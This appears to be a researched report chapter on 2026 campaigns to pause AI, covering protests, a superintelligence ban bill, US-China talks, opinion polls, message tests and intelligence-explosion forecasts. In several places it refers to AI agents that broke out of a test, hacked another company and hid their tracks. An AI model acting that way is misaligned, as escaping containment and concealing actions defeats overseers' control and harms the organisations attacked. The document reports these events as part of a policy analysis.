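Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for the October walkout, has seven quotations under the heading "In their own words". Two are from senators, and the others are from Hubinger, Coxon, Leo Gao of OpenAI, Amodei and Altman. Some of these people want less than the organisers do. Amodei writes that companies must improve their models more slowly, while Irreplaceable wants a freeze. Altman is quoted as saying that AI progress could go very badly in two ways, but the quotation ends after the first.

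The campaigners don't share one estimate either. Laiba Rehman, a student who put her astrophysics degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI and helped organise the emergency protest, believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. She told Huck, in *The people fighting back against an AI future*, that she cries about it a few times a week. Hubinger's figure leaves up to a 90% chance that people survive the decade. Both beliefs can justify a pause, but someone who thinks extinction could come within two years has little reason to wait for a new government department or a long negotiation.

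### "Freeze AI Now"

Several climate activists, leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to press for federal legislation, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). On 20 October its supporters rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses. Outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, about two dozen protesters held signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". They wanted AI development to pause while the public and Congress set rules.

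Irreplaceable lists 18 partner organisations. Stop the AI Race and David Krueger's group Evitable are mainly concerned with catastrophe. The others include National Nurses United, the environmental groups Food & Water Watch and Sunrise Movement, Women's March, and Schools Drop ICE, whose name refers to the US immigration enforcement agency. Irreplaceable says its supporters will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. In securitisation theory, careers, backyards, privacy and lives would be four separate referent objects, and the statement lists lives last.

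This breadth lets nurses, students and people who live near a data centre join without accepting any argument about superintelligence. Unions and climate groups bring members and staff who know how to run a campaign. They also bring smaller goals than a ban on superintelligence, some of which might be achievable. A local council, for example, may be able to refuse permission for a data centre. Fewer data centres would mean less computing power for training models, unless the companies built them elsewhere.

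The partners' problems have different remedies, though. If a company agreed to cool its data centre with recycled water and run it on solar power, people who came to the rally about water might reasonably claim a victory, but a model trained there would be just as dangerous as before. A freeze on new models would do little for people whose employers can replace them with existing ones. Huck sets Rehman's fears beside Microsoft's offer of buyouts to 60,000 employees, and a halt to future models would probably come too late for most of those employees. Police forces could also keep using their existing surveillance tools even during a freeze.

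The partners may therefore disagree about when a freeze should end. Someone worried about extinction might accept new models once scientists could show they were safe. A union might object more strongly to a safe and reliable system, because it would replace more union members. A government could divide the coalition by giving one group what it wants.

It is also hard to tell what the people at a "Freeze AI Now" rally believe. A woman with a sign about water may think talk of extinction is nonsense. Her presence shows that she objects to something about AI, but not that she accepts the extinction warning, as the Copenhagen School's theory requires of an audience.

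Irreplaceable's historical model is the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Its page says that experts called a freeze naive, that a million people filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982, and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". This account leaves out several years in which the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, in 1983, but the Senate did not, and President Reagan rejected the idea. He and Mikhail Gorbachev signed their first treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles in December 1987, after the Soviet leadership had changed. Historians still argue about how much the protests contributed. The page also says "They walked out in 1982", but 12 June was a Saturday. People give up more to join a weekday walkout than a weekend march, so a large crowd is harder to get.

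### A bill in Congress

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would enact most of the campaigners' demands. It would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the 2025 statement proposes a ban that could be lifted. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department was running and had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

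Sanders's bill would require developers to have a federal charter and to get approval before releasing any advanced model. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the bill also bans "AI building AI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology for destruction. Sanders said he had modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

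The bill's definition of superintelligence would cause trouble because it is so broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that only matches people AGI. A prosecutor might argue that some existing systems qualify, depending on how a court read "a broad range". The definition also mentions humanity and the nation in one clause, which covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

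The bill is an extraordinary measure, since Congress has never threatened programmers with 20 years in prison for making software too capable. Its sponsors talk about a threat to survival, but they want Congress to respond by passing a law through the usual committees and votes.

Employees of AI companies have supported the bill under their own names. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

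The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won both houses in November. Democrats will lead Congress from January, but unfinished bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

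Milder proposals have support from both parties. Days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Another Democrat and Republican proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. Neither includes a general pause. The campaigners' demands have reached the stage of a bill, but by late November no legislature seems to have enacted a pause or a ban.

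### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and Chinese governments were already discussing AI before the November marches. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

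When Trump told the UN that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", he may not have been answering the campaigners who ask him to ban it. He had told American officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He was renaming all AI, including the chatbots people already use, so campaigners now have to explain that they mean something else by the word.

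Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the plan in more detail on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November.

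| Result | Who announced it | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments, in September | Its scope and how it would work |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump, on 19 November | What "minimum" means |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, on 20 November | Whether it covers every decision or only major operations |

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured minimum guardrails but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major" operations. If the agreement covers all military decisions, it goes well beyond the November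 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

Both results rest on what American officials told reporters. China's foreign ministry said that Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the ministry's account does not describe a specific safety mechanism. Even the incident channel looked less settled than it had in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" it.

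The marchers had asked for a treaty banning superintelligence, but neither government announced one or agreed to negotiate one. The marches probably didn't produce the smaller results either, since the leaders had planned the incident channel and the dialogue two months earlier. An incident channel is still worth having if it works. It could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for an attack by the other, and neither would have to give up its research.

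The two leaders treated AI as both a shared danger and a contest in the same week. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to strong regulation. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Sears expected the fear of a rival to defeat cooperation, but here some cooperation remained possible as long as it didn't slow anyone down.

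### Small crowds, panic and lost inventions

The protests are easiest to criticise for their size. A student from Berkeley told AFP that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but that there would be silence if its members stopped, and a lot of noise if enough of them whispered together. That is a good reason for the marchers to carry on, but Irreplaceable's claim that "the people" should decide the future of AI instead of company bosses sounds unconvincing from a crowd of two dozen. Still, small crowds do not show that the public disagrees, because most people who hold a political opinion never march for it.

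Stephanie Wakefield, a geographer at Florida Atlantic University, argues that AI has replaced climate change as the main object of apocalyptic fear. In both cases, she writes, experts identify a threshold that people must not cross and then gain authority by guarding it. She thinks this leaves laboratories and safety organisations in control of a closed technology, contrary to the American tradition of letting people experiment. She accepts that AI brings real risks, such as a hack of the Pentagon or a giant privacy breach, but objects to treating it as a threat to humanity.

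Her warning about power resembles Wæver's, and it applies better to licences than to a ban, which would bind the large companies too. The comparison with climate change is also weak evidence that the fear is mistaken, because the warming was real. Wakefield then makes a rival claim of the kind de Wilde described, calling the loss of the frontier the "ultimate apocalypse that threatens America". Sanders answered the charge of panic by saying he would rather be called an alarmist than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel". That answer works if the danger is real, which his critics dispute.

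Others object that a halt would give up the benefits of AI. Trump told the UN that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Casar replied that nobody would take away people's ChatGPT. That reassures existing users, but the larger loss would be future discoveries, perhaps including new medicines. Campaigners for a pause can say that it would only delay these discoveries, but a permanent ban might prevent some of them.

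Not all the protesters want a permanent ban. Africanews' *US* (2026) reported that demonstrators gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices in November, after the company went public. Some carried signs against recursive self-improvement, and the crowd chanted that artificial superintelligence "is not a race, build it at a human pace". Taken literally, the chant allows companies to build superintelligence, which the marchers outside OpenAI had wanted Trump and Xi to prohibit.

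## What opinion surveys and message tests show

Polls are a better guide than protest turnout to whether the public accepts the warnings. But a voter may tell a pollster that AI frightens her, choose a candidate because of petrol prices, and never sign a petition about AI. Pollsters therefore need separate questions to measure how concerned people are about AI, how much it matters to them compared with other issues, and whether they are willing to act.

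Most of the recent polls are American because US pollsters ran many surveys in September and October 2026, between the summer's AI incidents and the midterm elections on 3 November.

### How many people fear extinction

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A week later, a Reuters/Ipsos poll with a differently worded question found that 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026).

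Politico's mid-September poll asked 2,064 adults how large the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these together and reported that 63% thought AI could destroy humanity, a figure Common Dreams used in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The total is 37% without the people who called the risk moderate.

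Older polls vary even more. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and Republicans told YouGov that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The next year, YouGov found that only 39% of Americans were concerned about AI possibly ending the human race, according to an essay in New Humanist. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, since almost anyone can agree that something "could eventually" happen without being concerned about it now.

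In YouGov's 2023 poll, 70% of respondents agreed with that year's one-sentence statement on extinction. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Someone who agrees with the statement wants governments to reduce the risk but might still think it is small.

### What changed after the attack

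The best way to see whether the attack on Hugging Face changed minds is to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster, which is possible for several questions. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* has Reuters/Ipsos figures on AI's effect on society. *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"*, by the Korean journalist 최, compares two Quinnipiac results on data centres. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports workers' answers to a question Gallup asks every year.

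| What people said | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and threaten humanity | About the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI has a negative effect on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| They oppose an AI data centre in their community | 65%, March 2026 | 72%, September 2026 |
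| The US should not use AI to choose military targets | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |
| Technology could make their own job obsolete | 20%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 |

Fear that AI will escape control hardly changed between the polls, although OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in that time. People were following the news, since 69% told Reuters/Ipsos in September that they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Perhaps those inclined to believe the warning already did. The share who think AI harms society rose three points, but this could be chance because the September poll had only 1,277 respondents. Opinion changed more on nearby or specific issues such as data centres, jobs and weapons.

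A June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk, can't by itself show that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years as warnings intensified, though it is the supposed source of that claim online. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and showing a two-year fall would also require an earlier survey with the same question and similar samples. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites the Seismic survey as evidence that concern was holding steady at around 60%, and Trippenbach and Scala work at Seismic. The claimed fall is therefore not sound evidence that extinction warnings put people off.

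### Slower, paused or stopped

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but the size of the majority depends on the choices a poll offers. A 2025 question covered in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) offered only two, getting AI right slowly or rushing and risking mistakes, and few people will favor risking mistakes. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and the Egyptian news outlet El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives all the results. The October figures come from an AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

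| Poll | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2023 | Slow down / speed up | 72% / 8% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Slowly and right / fast with mistakes | 77% / 23% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause / continue | 48% / 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing down is good / bad | 55% / 13% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop until evaluated / slow down / same pace / faster | 30% / 47% / 14% / 5% |
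| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Too fast / about right / too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% |

Politico found 48% support for a pause, but Quinnipiac found only 30% support for a stop, probably because many people prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers one. Campaigners can truthfully say that 77% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to slow down or stop, and opponents that two-thirds chose something other than stopping. The stop Quinnipiac described would also last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another September poll, in which very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely.

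Americans agree much more on ordinary regulation. Quinnipiac University found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That question at least mentions a drawback, though one that falls mostly on the companies. It also doesn't specify what the standards would cover, so one person may have had children's chatbots in mind and another escaped agents. In the Copenhagen School's terms, most Americans accept that there may be a threat to survival, but more of them want a response within normal politics than an emergency halt.

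None of these results measures support for a treaty with China, which the November marchers wanted. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, but 81% put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate. People can want both until they have to choose. A treaty might appeal to them because it promises safety without letting China get ahead, but its popularity would probably depend on whether they expected China to comply.

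### Whom people blame and whom they want to act

Americans have little trust in either AI companies or their government. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% thought the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that most wanted federal officials to have a major role in setting safety standards. Yet 57% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos in October that the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress.

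CBS News found that people wanted companies and government to share responsibility, and experts in the MIT survey gave much the same answer. Anyone who would rather wait for others to act can use shared responsibility as an excuse.

Neither party is yet identified with the issue. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. Few respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, though 67% disapproved of Trump's record on it. But about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and in Politico's poll 58% of respondents on the left and 44% on the right supported a pause.

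People also disagree about who would do the harm. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI against humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. A voter who mainly fears criminals and hostile states may be happy for a careful American company to build superintelligence, which the campaigners consider the most dangerous outcome.

### AI beside the cost of living

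AI ranks well below the economy and health care among people's political priorities. In October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to them, allowing them to choose several. The economy was chosen by 85%, the cost of living by 84%, health care by 69%, the war in Iran by 64% and AI by 35%, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). KSAT's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026) quotes a voter from Georgia who said, "We can barely afford anything." Someone in that position could reasonably rank AI lower.

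In Gallup's October poll, 30% of registered voters called building data centres extremely important to their vote. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports 50% for the economy and for health care, and 29% for climate change, the lowest of the eleven issues. Decades of IPCC reports have not made climate change a leading concern for American voters, so another expert report on AI probably won't make AI one.

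The economic side of AI draws more concern. Half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), compared with 21% for the stock market and 73% for the price of food and other goods.

The gap between belief and behaviour is even wider for extinction. If 17% of American adults really think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, that is about 45 million people, but only about 150 people came to OpenAI's office in November. Some respondents may have picked the most dramatic answer without much thought. Others may expect extinction only in the distant future, or believe they can't prevent it, as many Americans seem to have felt about nuclear war.

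### The case against leading with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners have made this problem worse by leading with extinction, and they recommend talking about jobs and children instead. They want governments to reduce the catastrophic risks, and they argue that politicians won't do so until AI matters more to voters. When few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials largely settle it among themselves.

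They name three psychological barriers to the extinction message. People avoid reminders of their own death, and tend to dismiss the message or cling harder to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could improve itself from a useful tool to a superhuman one within a few years. Finally, people pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

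Most of the research behind these barriers is about other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising, so it suggests why extinction messages might fail but doesn't show that they do. The campaign against nuclear weapons is also a counterexample. Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public. They reply that many viewers had lived through the Second World War and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This explains how the film overcame the third barrier, but those memories would also have made death harder to ignore, so the first barrier can't be as strong as they suggest.

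Their direct evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

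This method is good at ranking messages because respondents can't rate them all highly, but it gives only relative scores. If everyone in the sample would happily sign a petition about extinction, and even more happily sign one about jobs, extinction would still come last. The test also didn't require anyone to sign a petition.

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth out of six. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can sharply lower the average. In the mental health theme, a line about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score.

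Job loss, the winning theme, may still be hard to use. People in focus groups cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Many may also expect the losses to fall on others. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, while Gallup found that only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete.

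In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group, came closer to measuring action with a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI and could then sign a real petition for regulation, which more than a quarter did. Environmental harm scored highest on the trial's index of willingness to act and extinction scored lowest, with job losses in between. Extinction has therefore ranked last in two studies that used different methods in different countries. The most effective message differed between them, though the American test did not include the environment.

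Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the answer. They come from Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that presents the paper on its site as *From catastrophic to concrete*. They describe themselves as part of the AI safety community, so they have no obvious wish to play down the risk of extinction. But they had decided that the public needs mobilising before they tested how to do it, they chose the messages, and organisations like theirs would get the work if campaigners took the advice. More tests by people with nothing to gain would therefore be useful.

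Both studies also predate the attack on Hugging Face. Campaigners can now describe agents that broke out of a test, hacked another company and hid their tracks, which is a much more concrete example than nanomachines. Nobody seems to have tested such a message. Polls on loss of control have stayed steady, so the news alone probably did not persuade many more people.

### Whether one fear crowds out another

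Critics of the 2023 extinction statement argued that it distracted people from the harm AI does now. In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plan in advance so that they could not select favorable results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various dangers worried them.

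The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which headlines about catastrophic AI risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Respondents in every group remained more concerned about present harms. The study measured only short-term reactions to a few headlines, and years of alarming coverage might have a different effect.

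The experiments don't test the stronger version of the objection. Richards and colleagues were concerned about legislators' time and researchers' effort, and a parliament's time is far more limited than a citizen's capacity for worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers would have to study budgets and bills to test this objection.

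### What each message can win

The best argument against leading with everyday harms is that campaigners may win the wrong laws. Parents might get age limits on companion chatbots, and unions might get better redundancy pay. Both could be excellent policies, but neither would stop a company from training a model that nobody can control. Politicians could then say they had dealt with AI and move on to other issues.

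Trippenbach and colleagues reply that concern about jobs and children would create "policy demand" for deeper measures. Some laws could serve both purposes. A law that makes a company pay when its chatbot harms a child could, if written broadly, also make it pay when its agents hack a hospital. An independent auditor who checks how a model treats teenagers could also check how well the company isolates its agents. But the message test measured only which messages people found compelling, so it provides no evidence that people angry about jobs will go on to support controls on the most powerful models.

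The polls partly support the reply. Large majorities already support safety standards. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Since the public already favors regulation, campaigners have to make politicians fear losing votes over it, and everyday harms look better suited to that. The risk is that the public then has no further role, and experts and lobbyists decide what goes into the law.

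Warning about extinction may still work better with small audiences. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has used this message to win the public support of more than a hundred parliamentarians for AI safety measures. A legislator can spend an hour with the argument and ask questions, which someone choosing between four sentences in an online survey cannot do. The most drastic demands also need the extinction argument, since nobody could justify inspecting Chinese data centres to protect American teenagers from chatbots. And a campaigner who privately expects extinction but talks only about jobs will look dishonest when somebody finds out.

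The extinction message could also be dangerous if it succeeds. New Humanist warns that in a panic, AI experts could dismiss public consultation, judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries, and that the resulting laws would outlast the panic. Americans' preference for slowing AI down over stopping it offers some protection for now, but that preference might change after a worse attack.

On present evidence, messages about everyday harms work better than messages about extinction at making the wider public see AI as an important issue. Campaigners who want a ban will still have to explain the risk of extinction at some point, but when and how to do so is mostly guesswork. A useful experiment would give randomly chosen groups a message about jobs, children or extinction, ask them to support one specific measure, such as compulsory testing of models before release, and check six months later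 whether they had done anything to support it.

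## Whether slow reports and urgent campaigns help or hinder each other

A message about AI has to hold people's attention until somebody acts on it. Campaigners usually want action now, but the experts whose authority they rely on may need a year to write a report. The harm both groups worry about could be years away or might never happen. The table compares the cases on these points.

| Case | Who speaks | What is in danger | Measure requested | Whose acceptance it needs | Timescale |
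|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Scientists, diplomats, activists | People and states, low-lying islands first | Emissions cuts | Nearly every government | Decades, with an IPCC assessment every five to eight years |
| Pause letter, 2023 | A think tank, with scientists and executives | Human control of civilisation | A halt of at least six months | AI companies, then governments | Immediate |
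| Extinction statement, 2023 | AI scientists and company heads | The human species | "Global priority" | Not specified | None given |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts under Bengio | Human control of AI, among other things | None | None | About one edition a year, with scenarios for 2030 |
| "Situational Awareness", 2024 | A former OpenAI researcher | The United States and its allies | A government-led AI project | The American government | By 2027 or 2028 |
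| UN panel's brief, 2026 | Forty experts | Human control of AI | None | None | Ten weeks after the attack |
| Company heads, September 2026 | Amodei and Altman | Everyone | Slower progress | The American government and rival companies | Soon, without a date |
| Protests, 2025–2026 | Campaigners and a few politicians | Humanity, jobs, privacy | A pause, a ban or a treaty | Congress, Trump and Xi | Now |
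| Tests of public messages | Researchers and campaign strategists | Children, jobs or the species, depending on the message | Regulation | Voters | A single survey |

The International AI Safety Report and the UN brief assess the most evidence but make no requests, so someone else has to use the evidence to call for action.

### Evidence, attention and harm

Expert panels can take anywhere from ten weeks (the UN panel) to eight years (the IPCC) to assess evidence. Academic journals are slow too. Bareis and colleagues published their review of the literature on AI and existential risk sixteen months after searching for papers.

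Public attention usually moves faster than expert reports. In a 1972 essay, "Up and Down with Ecology", the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, and they become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. They lose interest as they learn what a solution would cost, and another issue takes its place. Downs argued from examples, not measurements. He also observed that agencies founded during the alarm tend to outlast it, as the British and American AI institutes have done under new names.

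In a 2019 article in *Nature Communications*, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported that a hashtag that reached Twitter's top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They found a similar acceleration in attention to films and books, but none for scientific papers or Wikipedia.

Neither study is about AI, but Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of New York Times articles on the subject. They found in 2017 that coverage had risen sharply since 2009 and that worries about losing control of AI had grown. Their data end long before ChatGPT, so we can't use them to judge how long the present wave of attention will last. American politicians and pollsters were still discussing July's attack in the autumn, much longer than a hashtag usually stays popular.

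People disagree most about when the harm would come, and the warnings in these campaigns range from two years to a decade. If the harm is ten years away, public attention will probably rise and fall several times first, and any law will have to stay in force even when attention is low.

### How a report ages

METR, one of the groups that investigated the July attack, estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Estimates of how quickly this length doubles range from about seven months, for 2019 to 2025, to about four months, in 2026 estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic.

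The length of tasks that the best AI system can do grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. If the best system can do two-hour tasks when one edition of an annual report appears, the best system should be able to do tasks of between about 6.6 and 16 hours by the next edition.

The real gap is a little longer, because the 2026 International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. If the next edition comes out in February 2027, anyone who consults the old one just before then will be using evidence at least fourteen months old. The growth over fourteen months is 4 to 11 times, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times over the ten weeks the UN panel needed. Over the eight years of an IPCC assessment, it would be 13,000 to 17 million times, which mainly shows that such a trend should not be extended that far.

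These figures are a weaker guide to danger than they seem. A system that can do tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as likely to escape control. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a computer can score, and many real jobs are messier. A system that fails half the time is also no use for work where mistakes have serious consequences. METR considers its measurements above sixteen hours unreliable, so the trend is now hard to read in the range of most interest.

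A report's test scores may also be useless after six months, while its explanation of why competition makes companies careless could stay valid for a decade. Bengio's team could deal with much of this problem by updating the test results every few months, as it began to do in late 2025, and leaving the rest for the annual edition.

### What each can give the other

Campaigners helped create demand for expert assessment with the 2023 extinction statement, which gave politicians a respectable reason to ask for what became the International AI Safety Report.

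Reports can in turn give campaigners authority. A minister who would never meet a protester may read a document that experts from 29 countries have reviewed. So far, campaigners have made little use of that authority and mostly quote individuals such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

A report can also be ready when the public starts paying attention. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, too quickly for anyone to do original research first. The FRONTIER Act's independent audits had been on the Future of Life Institute's list of measures since 2023. Experts who work out the details of such measures before the public is paying attention give legislators better proposals to copy.

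Campaigners sometimes make extreme demands in the hope that moderate ones will look reasonable by comparison. When this works, sociologists call it a positive radical flank effect. Herbert Haines showed in 1984 that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups had grown in the 1960s as more radical groups became prominent, though he couldn't rule out other reasons for the increase.

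In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group increases support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported the moderate group more when the radical group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but a radical agenda alone did not have this effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues later surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

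None of these studies concerns AI. PauseAI and its allies make radical demands but mostly use lawful, conventional tactics, a combination that did not increase support for a moderate group in the 2022 experiments. That would be a poor reason to adopt radical tactics, since the experiments did not measure whether laws passed. Senator Sanders's bill, with its long prison terms, may still make an audit requirement look mild to other senators, but nobody seems to have tested this.

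### A warning about an intelligence explosion

In early September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution" and that he expected AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Three weeks later he was one of 22 people who signed a paper that combines an assessment of evidence with requests to governments.

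In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress fast enough to produce years' worth of advances in months or less. The colleagues include Hinton, Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

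They describe a loop in which AI systems do more of the research, which produces better AI systems that do even more of it. Once these systems match experts at a running cost similar to today's, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

The loop could slow because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues use *r* for the balance between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty of discoveries. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite an earlier study that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else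 slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about eighteen months.

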